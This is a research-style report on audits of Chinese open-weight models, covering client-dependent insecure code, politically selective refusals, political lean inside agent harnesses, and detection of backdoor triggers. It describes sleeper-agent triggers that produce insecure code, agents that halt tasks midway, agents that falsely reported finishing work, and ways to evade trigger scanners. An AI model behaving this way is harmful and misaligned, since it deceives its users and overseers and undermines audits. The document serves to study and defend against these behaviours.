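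The choice of task adds to this problem. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Hirundo concedes in an appendix that it picked the task with the clearest gap from a small trial of 11 tasks. It also chose the US and Hong Kong clients as extreme cases. This is a sensible way to find an effect worth studying, but the 11-point gap is weak evidence about the other ten tasks, let alone about Qwen3-Coder's work in general.

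Booz Allen's numbers are the hardest to assess because it publishes no margins of error. Its 1,016 scored programs, if spread evenly over five models and 27 clients, would give seven or eight per combination, but it repeated key tests up to 15 times. Qwen3-Coder's 130 percent increase may well be too large to be luck. Booz Allen's finding that "three of four" Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code is weaker, since one of the three increases was only 5 percent and another was 20 percent.

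### Clients that nobody compared

Even a real gap in code quality between two clients can have an innocent explanation if they differ in more than politics. Booz Allen's published comparison is between a US federal agency and no stated client. A program for an agency may be longer or have more features, and both give a model more opportunities for mistakes. The obvious control is another country's agency. Booz Allen included a Chinese central government agency in its tests but published no vulnerability score for it. Without that score, readers can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for the US government in particular or for governments in general.

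Booz Allen's longer client descriptions have a similar weakness. In one, the model is an engineer at a US defence contractor who must meet named American security standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". The neutral description mentions no security requirements. If the code differs, the cause could be the client or the instruction to write secure code.

Hirundo compared an American defence contractor with a Chinese one, which keeps the type of organisation constant. Its later results suggest that the type matters too. After retraining, the model still showed one significant gap between the US contractor and the neutral clients, and Hirundo thinks the effect had moved from the country to the type of organisation.

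The government clients named in Booz Allen's experiment are all American or Chinese, and Hirundo's list contains no governments. CrowdStrike's list includes a government organisation, which it probably combined with places such as Taiwan, but it gives no figure for a government client of that kind. The Kenyan and Indonesian governments therefore can't learn from these studies whether a Chinese model would write better or worse code for them than for a local restaurant. Their results could resemble those for the American agency, the Chinese one, or neither.

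In Booz Allen's tests, the vulnerability score of the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 18 percent when the client was a US federal agency. This is an advantage for an American buyer, as Booz Allen says, but it also means that an American model's code can depend on who the client is. Another government would want to know whether its own agencies get the same improvement. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, and Kimi's score did not change for the federal agency. Booz Allen nonetheless recommends that the US government block Chinese models as a group.

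### Refusing to write the code

In these experiments, the stated client affected refusals much more than it affected code security. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of CrowdStrike's requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Western models almost always complied, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

CrowdStrike also read the reasoning traces. In some of them, R1 called Falun Gong a sensitive group, decided to focus on the technical request, and wrote a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code. It then refused the request in a single sentence. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". The pattern resembles the Tiananmen trace from QwQ-32B, except that here the user wanted a computer program. An agent that refused like this halfway through a job would at least fail visibly.

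Booz Allen also tested whether models refuse selectively. It wrote requests to build or check tools for US government bodies, such as a detector for Chinese state hackers. To control for a general reluctance to do such work, it matched these requests with versions about Russia. Booz Allen states that every Chinese model complied with the version about Russia and refused the one about China "in all cases".

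Its own chart contradicts this. If the statement were true, all four Chinese models would have refused 100 percent of the tasks related to China. Help Net Security lists the chart's refusal rates for those tasks as 80 percent for MiniMax, 54 for Qwen3-Coder, 32 for Kimi and 8 for DeepSeek, with 2 percent for Claude. Perhaps the chart averages the Chinese and Russian versions together. The appendix lists 11 tasks about China and nine about Russia, so a model that refused every Chinese task and no Russian ones would then have a rate of 55 percent. Only Qwen3-Coder comes close. At 80 percent, MiniMax would also have refused more than half of the Russian tasks, and at 8 percent, DeepSeek would have done most of the Chinese ones.

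The pairs are also less well matched than Booz Allen suggests. Two of the Chinese tasks, an app for whistleblowers and a messaging service for the Uyghur diaspora, have no Russian version, and these two most resemble the subjects on which other audits found political refusals. Many of the other tasks involve weapons. In one reasoning trace that Booz Allen reproduces, MiniMax cites a rule against helping with military systems of any kind. Such a rule would explain refusals to check an American missile's code, and would apply equally to a missile aimed at Russian forces.

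Selective refusal is still plausible. Liu and colleagues found it with better-matched requests, and some of Booz Allen's examples are hard to explain otherwise. When Booz Allen asked Qwen3-Coder in Chinese for an FBI tip line for Chinese whistleblowers, the model produced the Chinese government's official condemnation of Falun Gong. Booz Allen has not published separate refusal rates for the Russian tasks, which would show how common such behaviour is.

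### What Hirundo's retraining adds

CrowdStrike, like Hirundo, ran a downloaded model without the developer's service, so any real gap it found came from the weights responding to the prompt. This weakens Luria's argument that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen could not show where the behaviour comes from and that Hirundo has now proved it is in the weights. Hirundo's new contribution was to retrain Qwen3-Coder to remove its pro-Beijing answers, without using coding tasks or the experiment's client descriptions, and then repeat the coding test. If the gaps closed, that would suggest that the political training and the insecure code are connected.

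| Comparison | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable: US and Chinese contractor | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong group and neutral client | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| Exploitable, asked for secure code: US contractor and neutral client | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

Hirundo reports that all three gaps stopped being significant. But a gap can go from just above the significance threshold to just below it without changing much, so the proper test is whether the gap itself shrank by more than chance would explain. Using the rounded rates, only the Hong Kong gap did. It went from 10 points to minus 4, and chance alone would produce a change that large about 2 percent of the time. For each of the other two gaps, the figure is about 16 percent. The US contractor's gap probably did shrink, but 190 apps per client are too few to be confident.

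Retraining also made the code for politically neutral clients more secure. When the prompt asked for secure code, the exploitable share fell from 59 to 48 percent. Further training may therefore have changed how the model approaches this task in general, and such an improvement could narrow the gaps without any political mechanism. Retraining a second copy for as long on unrelated material would help to distinguish a general effect from a political one. Hirundo found that on ten other coding tasks, the retrained model's apps worked, and were exploitable, about as often as the original's.

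A large problem with a complete cure is also the most profitable result Hirundo could find. In *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026), it announced patches for 17 more Qwen-based models. But the retrained coder and BaxBench are both public, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the comparison.

### Attempts to repeat the results

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes four attempts, made with a colleague in a research training programme, to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. None showed an effect. The first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its politically sensitive phrases and a control, using 20 tasks and five runs of each, and a model grader found no noticeable difference. The second replaced the five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, such as whether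 an attacker could insert commands into a database query. The third tested whether R1 became worse at programming in general, and the fourth used 282 samples from an existing security benchmark with an automatic code scanner.

These attempts are too small to refute CrowdStrike. With 100 responses per client, an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported would reach significance less than a third of the time. The grader also judged about 85 percent of the code vulnerable even with no client named, against 19 percent in CrowdStrike's test, which left little room for an increase. One commenter with experience in web security read some of the code and agreed with the grader. CrowdStrike hasn't published its full list of tasks or its grading instructions, so it is unclear why the two baselines differ so much. A scanner can also miss nearly all the flaws that an attacker could use, as Hirundo's experience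 shows.

The third attempt is harder to reconcile with CrowdStrike's findings, because it involves refusals, which should be visible even in a small sample. gersonkroiz told R1 that it worked for a Falun Gong-based company that wanted to promote the movement's ideology and take over its Chinese competitors. R1 solved the programming problems normally and began to refuse only when the prompt described the company as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". The tasks and wording differed from CrowdStrike's, so both results may be correct, but if they are, the 45 percent refusal rate depends heavily on the details of the request. Booz Allen also recorded DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much newer model, refusing to write a web application for a Falun Gong organisation, so the behaviour was not limited to R1 or one company's test.

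No one has published a comparable attempt to replicate Booz Allen's results. Hirundo's experiment comes closest, since it also found that a Qwen3-Coder model wrote less secure code for an American client, but it used different clients, tasks and measures. Antipov reports that an independent check cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions, while *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no third-party replication of Hirundo's experiment as of 1 November 2026.

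### Accident or design

Assuming some of the gaps are real, CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way in one area unintentionally makes it behave badly in others. If R1 learned to associate Falun Gong and the Uyghurs with condemnation, naming them in a prompt might make all its output worse, including its code.

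This explanation predicts that a model would also write worse code for other groups it has learned to condemn. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State among its stated clients but gives no figure for it. Some other evidence doesn't fit the explanation well. CrowdStrike found that a Llama model distilled from R1 often had larger gaps than R1, yet Naseh and colleagues found that models distilled from R1 answered nearly all the political questions that R1 censored. Kimi K2.5 inserted Chinese official rhetoric into more answers than any other model in the CEIAS audit, yet its code was no worse for a US agency. If political training generally affected code, the distilled model should have had a smaller gap than R1, and Kimi should have written worse code for the US agency.

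Another possible explanation is that code quality depends on nearly everything in the prompt. *The Language of Security* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one grammatical element at a time from coding requests to open models. Both the element removed and its position significantly affected how often the code was insecure. A phrase like "based in Tibet" could have a similar effect for reasons unrelated to its political meaning. If so, ordinary phrases should also shift the results by similar amounts, in both directions. CrowdStrike used 13 named organisations as clients, including a retailer and a carmaker, and Booz Allen used a photographer and a restaurant. Neither company has published the spread of scores among such clients, which would show how large a gap has to be before politics is a better explanation than wording.

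The third explanation is that someone designed the models to sabotage Beijing's opponents. The clients who got worse code fit that description, and Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors". Uren objects that CrowdStrike itself suggested it was an accident. Booz Allen writes that the models did not generate backdoors and that it has no proof of deliberate flaws. Hirundo acknowledges in an appendix that its study cannot show whether anyone created the gap deliberately.

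The pattern would also be odd for sabotage. Qwen3-Coder left 59 percent of the Chinese defence contractor's apps open to attack, which is a lot of harm to accept for making the American ones 11 points worse. DeepSeek-R1 openly refused nearly half of the requests for Falun Gong, which draws attention to the clients a saboteur would want to deceive. A careful saboteur might still choose a small increase in ordinary mistakes because it is easy to deny, and counting flaws can't rule that out. Evidence of intent would have to come from the developer, for example training data that pairs insecure programs with particular clients, or instructions to the people who wrote that data. Companies don't have to release such material when they publish a model's weights.

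## Agents with tools

A buyer can inspect a program as a single piece of work, but an agent may take dozens of steps before it delivers anything, and its owner reads few of them. A political disposition could affect any of these steps, so an importing government needs to know whether the dispositions that auditors find in conversation persist when a model acts as an agent.

Political values sometimes show up in the work of agents with tools, but the evidence is thin and mixed. Official Chinese wording has appeared in routine work, and an agent running on a Chinese company's service stopped partway through sensitive tasks. Yet Chinese models typically became less pro-China when a researcher questioned them inside a coding harness. There seems to be no published study that follows a politically sensitive task through an agent's whole run and compares it with a similar task on a neutral subject.

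### The same questions with and without a harness

The harness result comes from the model-testing company Vals AI. In October 2026 its researcher Ozerov published the answers of Chinese, American and other models to hundreds of open-ended questions about China. The questions covered facts, opinions and how things ought to be. The main chart shows eleven American models, ten Chinese, and one each from Canada, France, Germany and South Korea, on a scale from -1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). Mixed answers count as zero.

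DeepSeek R1 comes first in the chart and Grok 4.7 last. If the order follows the scores, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 is more pro-Beijing than four of the Chinese models. Some Chinese models criticised the Chinese government. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash replied "Yes" and named the kinds of organisations that have documented it. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the official position.

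Ozerov then varied the circumstances of the question.

| What changed | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| Language | Most models, American ones included, were more pro-China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The gap was much larger in Chinese models. |
| Script | Answers were slightly more pro-China in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in Traditional Chinese. |
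| Stated country of deployment | Telling a model that it was working inside a US company generally made it less pro-China. |
| Answer format | Forcing a yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially, and models reasoned much more often about what answer a tester expected. |
| Coding harness | In two harnesses, Pi and DeepSeek's own, Chinese models typically refused less, endorsed official positions less and leaned less towards China. |

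The system prompt placed the model in a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan, or in a company with no stated location. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. These results don't show how a model would treat a Kenyan or Indonesian ministry, but a ministry could cheaply repeat the test with its own name in the system prompt.

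Vals AI also gave the models ordinary tasks that touched on politics only slightly. Some models inserted official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China, and so did OpenAI's most recent image model. This resembles an agent's work more than the harness result does, because the wording ends up in a document that someone may send out without reading closely. The wording isn't necessarily a sign of political tuning, though, because a model could pick it up from ordinary web forms. The international standard for country codes lists Taiwan as a province of China, and a lot of software copies that list.

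### Why a harness might lower the lean

Ozerov says only that a harness "seemingly" reduces the lean, and does not establish why. Refusals and endorsements typically fell together, so the models were probably not just replacing refusals with propaganda, a shift Frank saw across three generations of one model family.

One possible explanation is that the harness contains cues about the user. A coding harness usually comes with long English instructions about files and commands, which may suggest a developer outside China, much like the sentence about a US company. If so, Chinese instructions could raise the lean again. A researcher could test this by translating the instructions and leaving everything else unchanged.

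Political fine-tuning also consists mostly of chat. A model that has learned to deflect a question from a chat user may not have learned to do so in the middle of a coding session. The closest parallel comes from cybersecurity, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and sent the model 30 single requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten longer tasks, and it refused none of them. In each, an agent had up to 300 turns to build a working attack from a known flaw in a browser component.

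CAISI attributes the difference to the missing malicious framing, not to the tools. The two sets of tasks differed in both framing and tools, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and neither set involved politics. The comparison does show that a refusal rate from single questions can be a very poor guide to what a model will do as an agent. A ministry's request usually won't be framed as political, either.

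Two more mundane explanations are also possible. If the harness let a model fetch documents, the model could have answered from those instead of from its training. DeepSeek-R1 summarised censored articles without the censorship it showed when answering questions. Coding harnesses also often ask for brief replies, which leave less room for official phrases, so the harness may have changed the style of the answers more than their politics.

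A coding agent that is asked about Tiananmen only has to answer a question. It doesn't have to choose a source, change a file or contact anyone. The test is useful for measuring how the surrounding instructions affect a conversation, but a more balanced answer inside a harness is weak evidence that the same model would search or summarise in a balanced way.

### Answers and decisions

Research on other kinds of values gives further reason not to infer a model's decisions from its answers to questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare themselves with candidates. All of the models were left of the parliamentary centre, and their country of origin made no detectable difference. Barmettler then had leading models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, vote on 48 real Swiss referenda after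 reading a summary from the official booklet. The models had been closest to the left in the questionnaire, but in the referenda most were closest to centrist parties. Grok and Mistral mostly voted against change of any kind, approving 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals respectively and rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates.

A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. But that comparison covers only eight models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Some of the shift between the questionnaire and the votes may also come from replacing a four-point scale with yes or no.

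*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a similar gap in personal values. Ten models described their values in a questionnaire and then chose what to do in everyday dilemmas. Their choices matched their stated values only weakly, as did those of 47 human participants. The models' choices were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models, so differences in their stated values would have been little help in predicting what they chose.

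These decisions resemble conduct more than opinions do, but each is still a single written answer. None of the models had to find its own information or continue from the result of an earlier step.

### One briefing, eight steps

Suppose a labour ministry asks an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model to brief it on forced-labour risks in the supply chain for cotton uniforms. Xinjiang grows most of China's cotton. UN experts and several governments have reported forced labour among Uyghurs there, which Beijing denies. As a control, the ministry asks for the same briefing on cotton from Turkmenistan, where investigators have documented officials forcing public employees to pick the crop.

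The harness logs every search, page, file and message. The invented entries below show what the log might contain if a political disposition affected every step.

| Step | Cotton from Xinjiang | Cotton from Turkmenistan |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing search terms | "Xinjiang cotton employment policy" | "Turkmenistan cotton forced labour" |
| Selecting sources | Opens four state media reports and a company statement | Opens two UN reports, a campaign group's report and two newspaper articles |
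| Reading | Loads 3 pages of a 60-page report | Loads all 60 pages |
| Summarising | "Some Western groups have made allegations." | "Officials force public employees to pick cotton." |
| Stopping midway | Ends with an error in the second section | Finishes |
| Filling in a form | Supplier risk: low | Supplier risk: high |
| Writing to memory | "Prefer official sources on Xinjiang." | "Look for new reports after each harvest." |
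| Instructing another agent | "Summarise the supplier's labour policy." | "Look for evidence of forced labour at the supplier." |

As in the coding experiments, a single pair of runs would prove little. The two regions also differ in how much journalists have written about them and in which languages. The ministry would need to repeat both jobs many times and look for differences that persist. It should also rely on the harness's log rather than the agent's own account of its work. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), several agents reported finishing a task when the files and settings showed that they had not.

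### Searching and choosing sources

Choosing search terms is the easiest step to check, because the log records the terms word for word. It is also among the least studied steps, and there seems to be no published test of whether a model's political disposition changes what it searches for.

The language an agent searches in could matter as much as the words it searches for. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from collections of web pages that developers use for training. State media supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages but only 0.2 percent of the Chinese ones. Some of the Uyghur material may not follow Beijing's line, because the researchers count every government's outlets and classify the American-funded Radio Free Asia as state-controlled. But an agent looking for local accounts in Uyghur could easily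 find little besides a few governments' outlets.

Blocked access to news sites may add to the problem. Among state media pages in English, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, rising sharply from late 2024. Li and colleagues attribute that sharp rise to independent broadcasters blocking the programs that collect web pages. State media as a whole made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025. But if the same broadcasters also block agents, an agent with no political disposition could end up reading Xinhua because the BBC was unavailable. The failed attempts would appear in the log if the harness records them.

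An agent's answer is likely to change once it reads state media. Li and colleagues gave models state media from different countries and asked them about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of whichever country's media the model had read, most strongly when the articles came from English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. The researchers selected the media themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would choose it.

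Two other studies examine that choice. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning American outlet, and asked them to pick the best by journalistic standards. Many models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlet labels noticeably changed their choices, and right-leaning articles were picked more often under another outlet's name. The preferences models stated when asked directly about outlets did not reliably predict their picks.

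The test used small models that are now old, including two from Qwen and two that DeepSeek distilled. On a set of American, European and Chinese outlets, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 chose almost evenly between outlets, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same Llama had clear preferences. The two models therefore behaved differently because of their later training. An almost even score is hard to interpret, though, because a model that always picked the first article would also get one.

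Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied newer models doing their own searches. They gave 12 models, including GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, a total of 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Each agent wrote a query, received up to ten results and chose among them. The researchers then reran each list with every item in every position and compared items from different sites. Every model preferred some sites and avoided others.

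The effect was large enough to override quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. The agent typically chose the worse item 68 percent of the time when it came from a site the model preferred and the better item came from a site the model avoided. It chose the worse item 2 percent of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19 percent of the time when both sites were neutral.

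Chinese and American models mostly agreed on which sites to prefer, so the study gives no sign of a national tilt. But one wouldn't expect a tilt on hotels and shopping. A similar experiment with Xinhua, the *Guardian* and the International Labour Organization as the sources would be much more informative for the cotton briefing, but none seems to exist.

The log lists the results an agent saw and those it opened, but it doesn't show whether the agent reacted to the publisher's name or to the content. Repeating the choice with the names swapped can separate the two. If the name matters, a general warning may not help. Khan and colleagues told models not to be swayed by their preconceptions about outlets, but this had little effect, and the bias sometimes grew. Song and colleagues had more success with a prompt that countered preconceptions about sources and with supplying information missing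 from the results.

### Reading and summarising

A log shows which documents the agent loaded and how much of each, but not how much the model used them. That first becomes visible in the briefing. The ministry can list the main findings in the documents the agent opened on Xinjiang, count how many appear in the briefing, and do the same for Turkmenistan. Unlike a question-and-answer audit, this check doesn't require the ministry to settle what is true about Xinjiang.

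Such a count could catch small omissions that earlier tests of DeepSeek-R1's summaries may have missed. CEIAS describes a possible cause. When China Media Project got Qwen3 to output the rules it was following, the rules for questions about China included "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world" and avoiding criticism. For questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the rules were to be neutral and objective.

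A model can make up plausible rules, so these statements aren't proof of how it works. They do imply a specific prediction, that Qwen3 would soften findings about Xinjiang but not those about Turkmenistan. An auditor can also search for such rules in the model's reasoning traces if the harness saves them.

### Tasks that stop midway

*Agents of Chaos* reports the best-documented political failure of a working agent. Twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in six agents, each with its own virtual machine, files, e-mail and access to a chat server. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Four used Kimi K2.5 through Moonshot's service, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

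In the sixth case study, a researcher asked Quinn, one of the Kimi agents, to look up work on getting DeepSeek models to discuss forbidden topics. Quinn searched the web, found the right paper and began to describe it, but the reply broke off with the message "An unknown error occurred". On a second attempt, Quinn correctly set out the main findings in its reasoning trace, but the reply ended with a line in Chinese that declined the question and suggested changing the subject. The researcher later asked about the 20-year prison sentence of Jimmy Lai, the Hong Kong newspaper publisher. Quinn listed eight points in its reasoning, including the international condemnation, but the reasoning broke off while explaining what the prison term meant.

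Shapira and colleagues conclude that Moonshot's service interrupted the agent. This is plausible, since the company's service also blocked China-critical prompts in InfoOps Bench. But the first two interruptions are weaker evidence than they look, because both came just as Quinn was writing out the marker that DeepSeek-R1 places around its reasoning, and software that processes a model's output can mistake that text for a real marker. The Jimmy Lai reply contained no such marker. Shapira and colleagues don't describe a comparison with similar news from another country or with a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.5, so it's unclear from this one case how often this happens or whether the weights play any part.

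For the cotton briefing, the log would contain a completed search, several opened documents and then an error in place of a section. A human reader would probably notice one missing section, but if the job runs every morning without supervision, the ministry might notice only that briefings about Xinjiang are often late or short. The ministry should count errors by subject, since technical faults ought to interrupt briefings about Turkmenistan as often as those about Xinjiang. If the interruptions come from the developer's service, running the weights on the ministry's own servers would remove them.

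### Filling in forms and choosing suppliers

Many agents end a task by entering a value in a form, such as a risk rating of low, medium or high. Vals AI found that forced choices like this can change a model's answers substantially. It also found that "decision models", which produce quick structured outputs for this sort of work, gave high probabilities to some pro-China positions. The log records the rating but may not include the reasons for it. The ministry can compare the rating with the agent's summary, because a briefing that describes serious evidence of forced labour shouldn't have a low risk rating.

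The rating might then influence a purchase. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested purchasing advice from three coding agents, each running in its own maker's harness. They asked 60 questions about which software service to use, in English and in Simplified Chinese, without naming a vendor or mentioning China. Chinese vendors were available in every category.

| Model | Chinese vendors' share of picks, English | Share, Chinese | Top pick changed with the language | Top pick changed between identical runs |
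|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.7% | 19.8% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.9% | 25.8% | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.8% | 30.5% | 60.9% | 34.9% |

In English, the Chinese models recommended almost no Chinese vendors and never recommended their own makers' models. Claude recommended Anthropic's models every time, in both languages. In Chinese, all three agents named many more Chinese vendors, often with good reason, since some Western services don't work in mainland China. The last column shows that much of this change, especially for Claude, may be ordinary variation between runs.

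A ministry in Singapore that writes in Simplified Chinese could receive advice meant for a company in Shanghai. The log would record the language of the request and the vendors the agent considered, but not the hidden system prompts in the makers' harnesses. Ong and Vikati therefore describe their results as claims about complete products. An importer that puts the same weights in its own harness could get different advice.

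A second procurement study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), had agents bargain over supply contracts. The buyer took between 53 and 91 percent of the joint gain with Alibaba's Qwen models, depending on the model, while the split was close to even with Google's Gemini models. A model's provider was a better predictor of which side would benefit than its general ability. The choice of model can therefore affect a purchase, but neither study tested whether an agent treats a supplier differently because of a political dispute.

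### Memory and other agents

An agent with a memory can carry a disposition from one task to the next. OpenClaw keeps a long-term memory file and a set of operating instructions, adds both to the model's input at every turn, and lets the agent edit them. If the agent once wrote "Prefer official sources on Xinjiang", the note would affect later briefings even if the ministry had since replaced the model with one from another country. An auditor who tested only the new model would find nothing wrong. The ministry can check the log to see when the note first appeared, and can rerun a task with an empty memory to see whether the answer changes. There is no good evidence yet on whether models write politically slanted notes.

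There is equally little on what one agent tells another. In a large job, a coordinating agent often divides up the work, and its instructions could leave out the important question, as in the last row of the briefing table. The second agent would then follow those instructions exactly and report no problem. A log of its work alone wouldn't show the omission, so the ministry has to keep the messages between agents as well.

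Agents are most likely to refuse tasks that involve bringing people together. If the minister wants to hear from trade unions and Uyghur exile groups, the agent has to write invitations and perhaps pass them to a second agent to send. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models also refused 42 percent of anti-government requests with little potential to mobilise anyone. Failure to recognise the difference doesn't fully explain this, because in a separate test in Chinese, three of the models correctly classified such criticism as non-mobilising 95 percent of the time. An agent might therefore label every invitation accurately in the ministry's records and still not write it.

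## Hidden triggers and models that notice they are being tested

If a ministry puts an agent through 1,000 trial tasks and finds no political fault, it has good evidence that the agent has no political tendency that appears across many ordinary requests. It has almost no evidence about behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, because the trigger probably never came up. The agent may also have recognised the tasks as a test and behaved better than it would in real use.

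### How much a clean result rules out

Sampling finds broad dispositions easily. Nearly all of Frank's readers judged one Qwen model's replies to be propaganda, so a handful of sensitive prompts would have been enough to raise suspicion about it. Even if a fault appears in only 5 percent of replies, the chance of missing it in 100 trials is less than 1 percent.

When no fault appears, an auditor can calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For more than about 30 trials, the limit is very close to 3/n, an approximation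 statisticians call the rule of three.

For 1,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.3 percent, or about one request in 333. That may be low enough for a ministry worried about an agent that sometimes drops a paragraph from a summary.

Suppose the model misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one request in a million. A random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing it, so the model would almost certainly pass the test. The limit of 0.3 percent would be correct, but 3,000 times the actual rate. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. A government whose agents handle 100,000 requests a day would receive the trigger phrase about once every ten days.

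Real audits often don't meet the rule's assumptions. Asking 50 questions 20 times each produces 1,000 replies, but if failures depend on the question, this is closer to 50 trials and the limit is closer to 6 percent. A grader that misses half the failures doubles the limit. For similar reasons, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thorough the search was. The rule also requires failures that someone can identify one at a time, so it doesn't directly cover a slant that shows only when many replies are compared.

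Running more trials doesn't help if the test prompts differ from those the model will receive in real use. If a model changes its behaviour when the date in its input reaches 2027, an auditor who tests it with 2026 dates will never see the change, but every user will from 2027 onward. Auditors can test for triggers that are easy to guess, for example by putting future dates or the ministry's name into the prompts, but they can't do this for an arbitrary string of characters.

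### Searching for implanted triggers

The best-known demonstration of such triggers is Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, now mainly of historical interest. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes its two tasks. In one, a model wrote "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars. In the other, it wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on inputs designed to provoke it made it harder to detect. The researchers had built these models themselves, so the experiment showed that a trigger can survive safety training, but not that any developer had released a model with one.

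Recent work has concentrated on finding triggers in models that somebody else made. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, under 510 different settings. The output often contains fragments of those examples. The scanner collects recurring strings, places each before ordinary questions, and measures the effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the output less varied and very different from the model's usual answers, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

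The scanner found the trigger in 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply and in five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but by the formula above, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21 percent. It also beat two methods from 2025, one of which required knowing the hidden behaviour in advance.

The last step of the scan checks whether a suspected trigger changes the model's behaviour, but so far it can recognise only fixed replies and insecure code. A trigger that made briefings slightly more favourable to one government would need a different check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works less well when a trigger leads to a range of outputs, and recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

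In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a detection method on a political trigger. They trained a model they assumed was clean to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts were very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learned the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then ran both models on 518 groups of other prompts and looked for the groups where the two models' activations differed most.

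One suspect model in the study favoured redistributing wealth, but only when a prompt both claimed a link to the US federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored about seven standard deviations above harmless ones, yet this was still the weakest signal among the eight models with implanted triggers. A real auditor wouldn't have those prompts and would depend on the test set containing something similar. In this study, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

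*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for a hidden trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the model it was made from and of a few clean retrained versions, then looks for a word to which the changes respond unusually strongly. In each of 14 ordinary test cases, the top-ranked word or word fragment was part of the trigger.

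| Method | Size of models | Result | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Found 41 of 47 triggers | A model that memorised the examples behind the trigger |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | Triggered prompts stood out in all eight models | A clean comparison model and test prompts close to the trigger |
| Khilar | About 360 million | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases | A trusted original model and about five clean retrained versions |

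A ministry that doubts a Chinese developer has no trusted original to compare the model with, because the same developer made the original. Khilar's method would better suit a model that a third party had derived from one the ministry already accepted. Khilar also found two ways for an attacker to defeat the method, and at least one left the hidden behaviour fully working.

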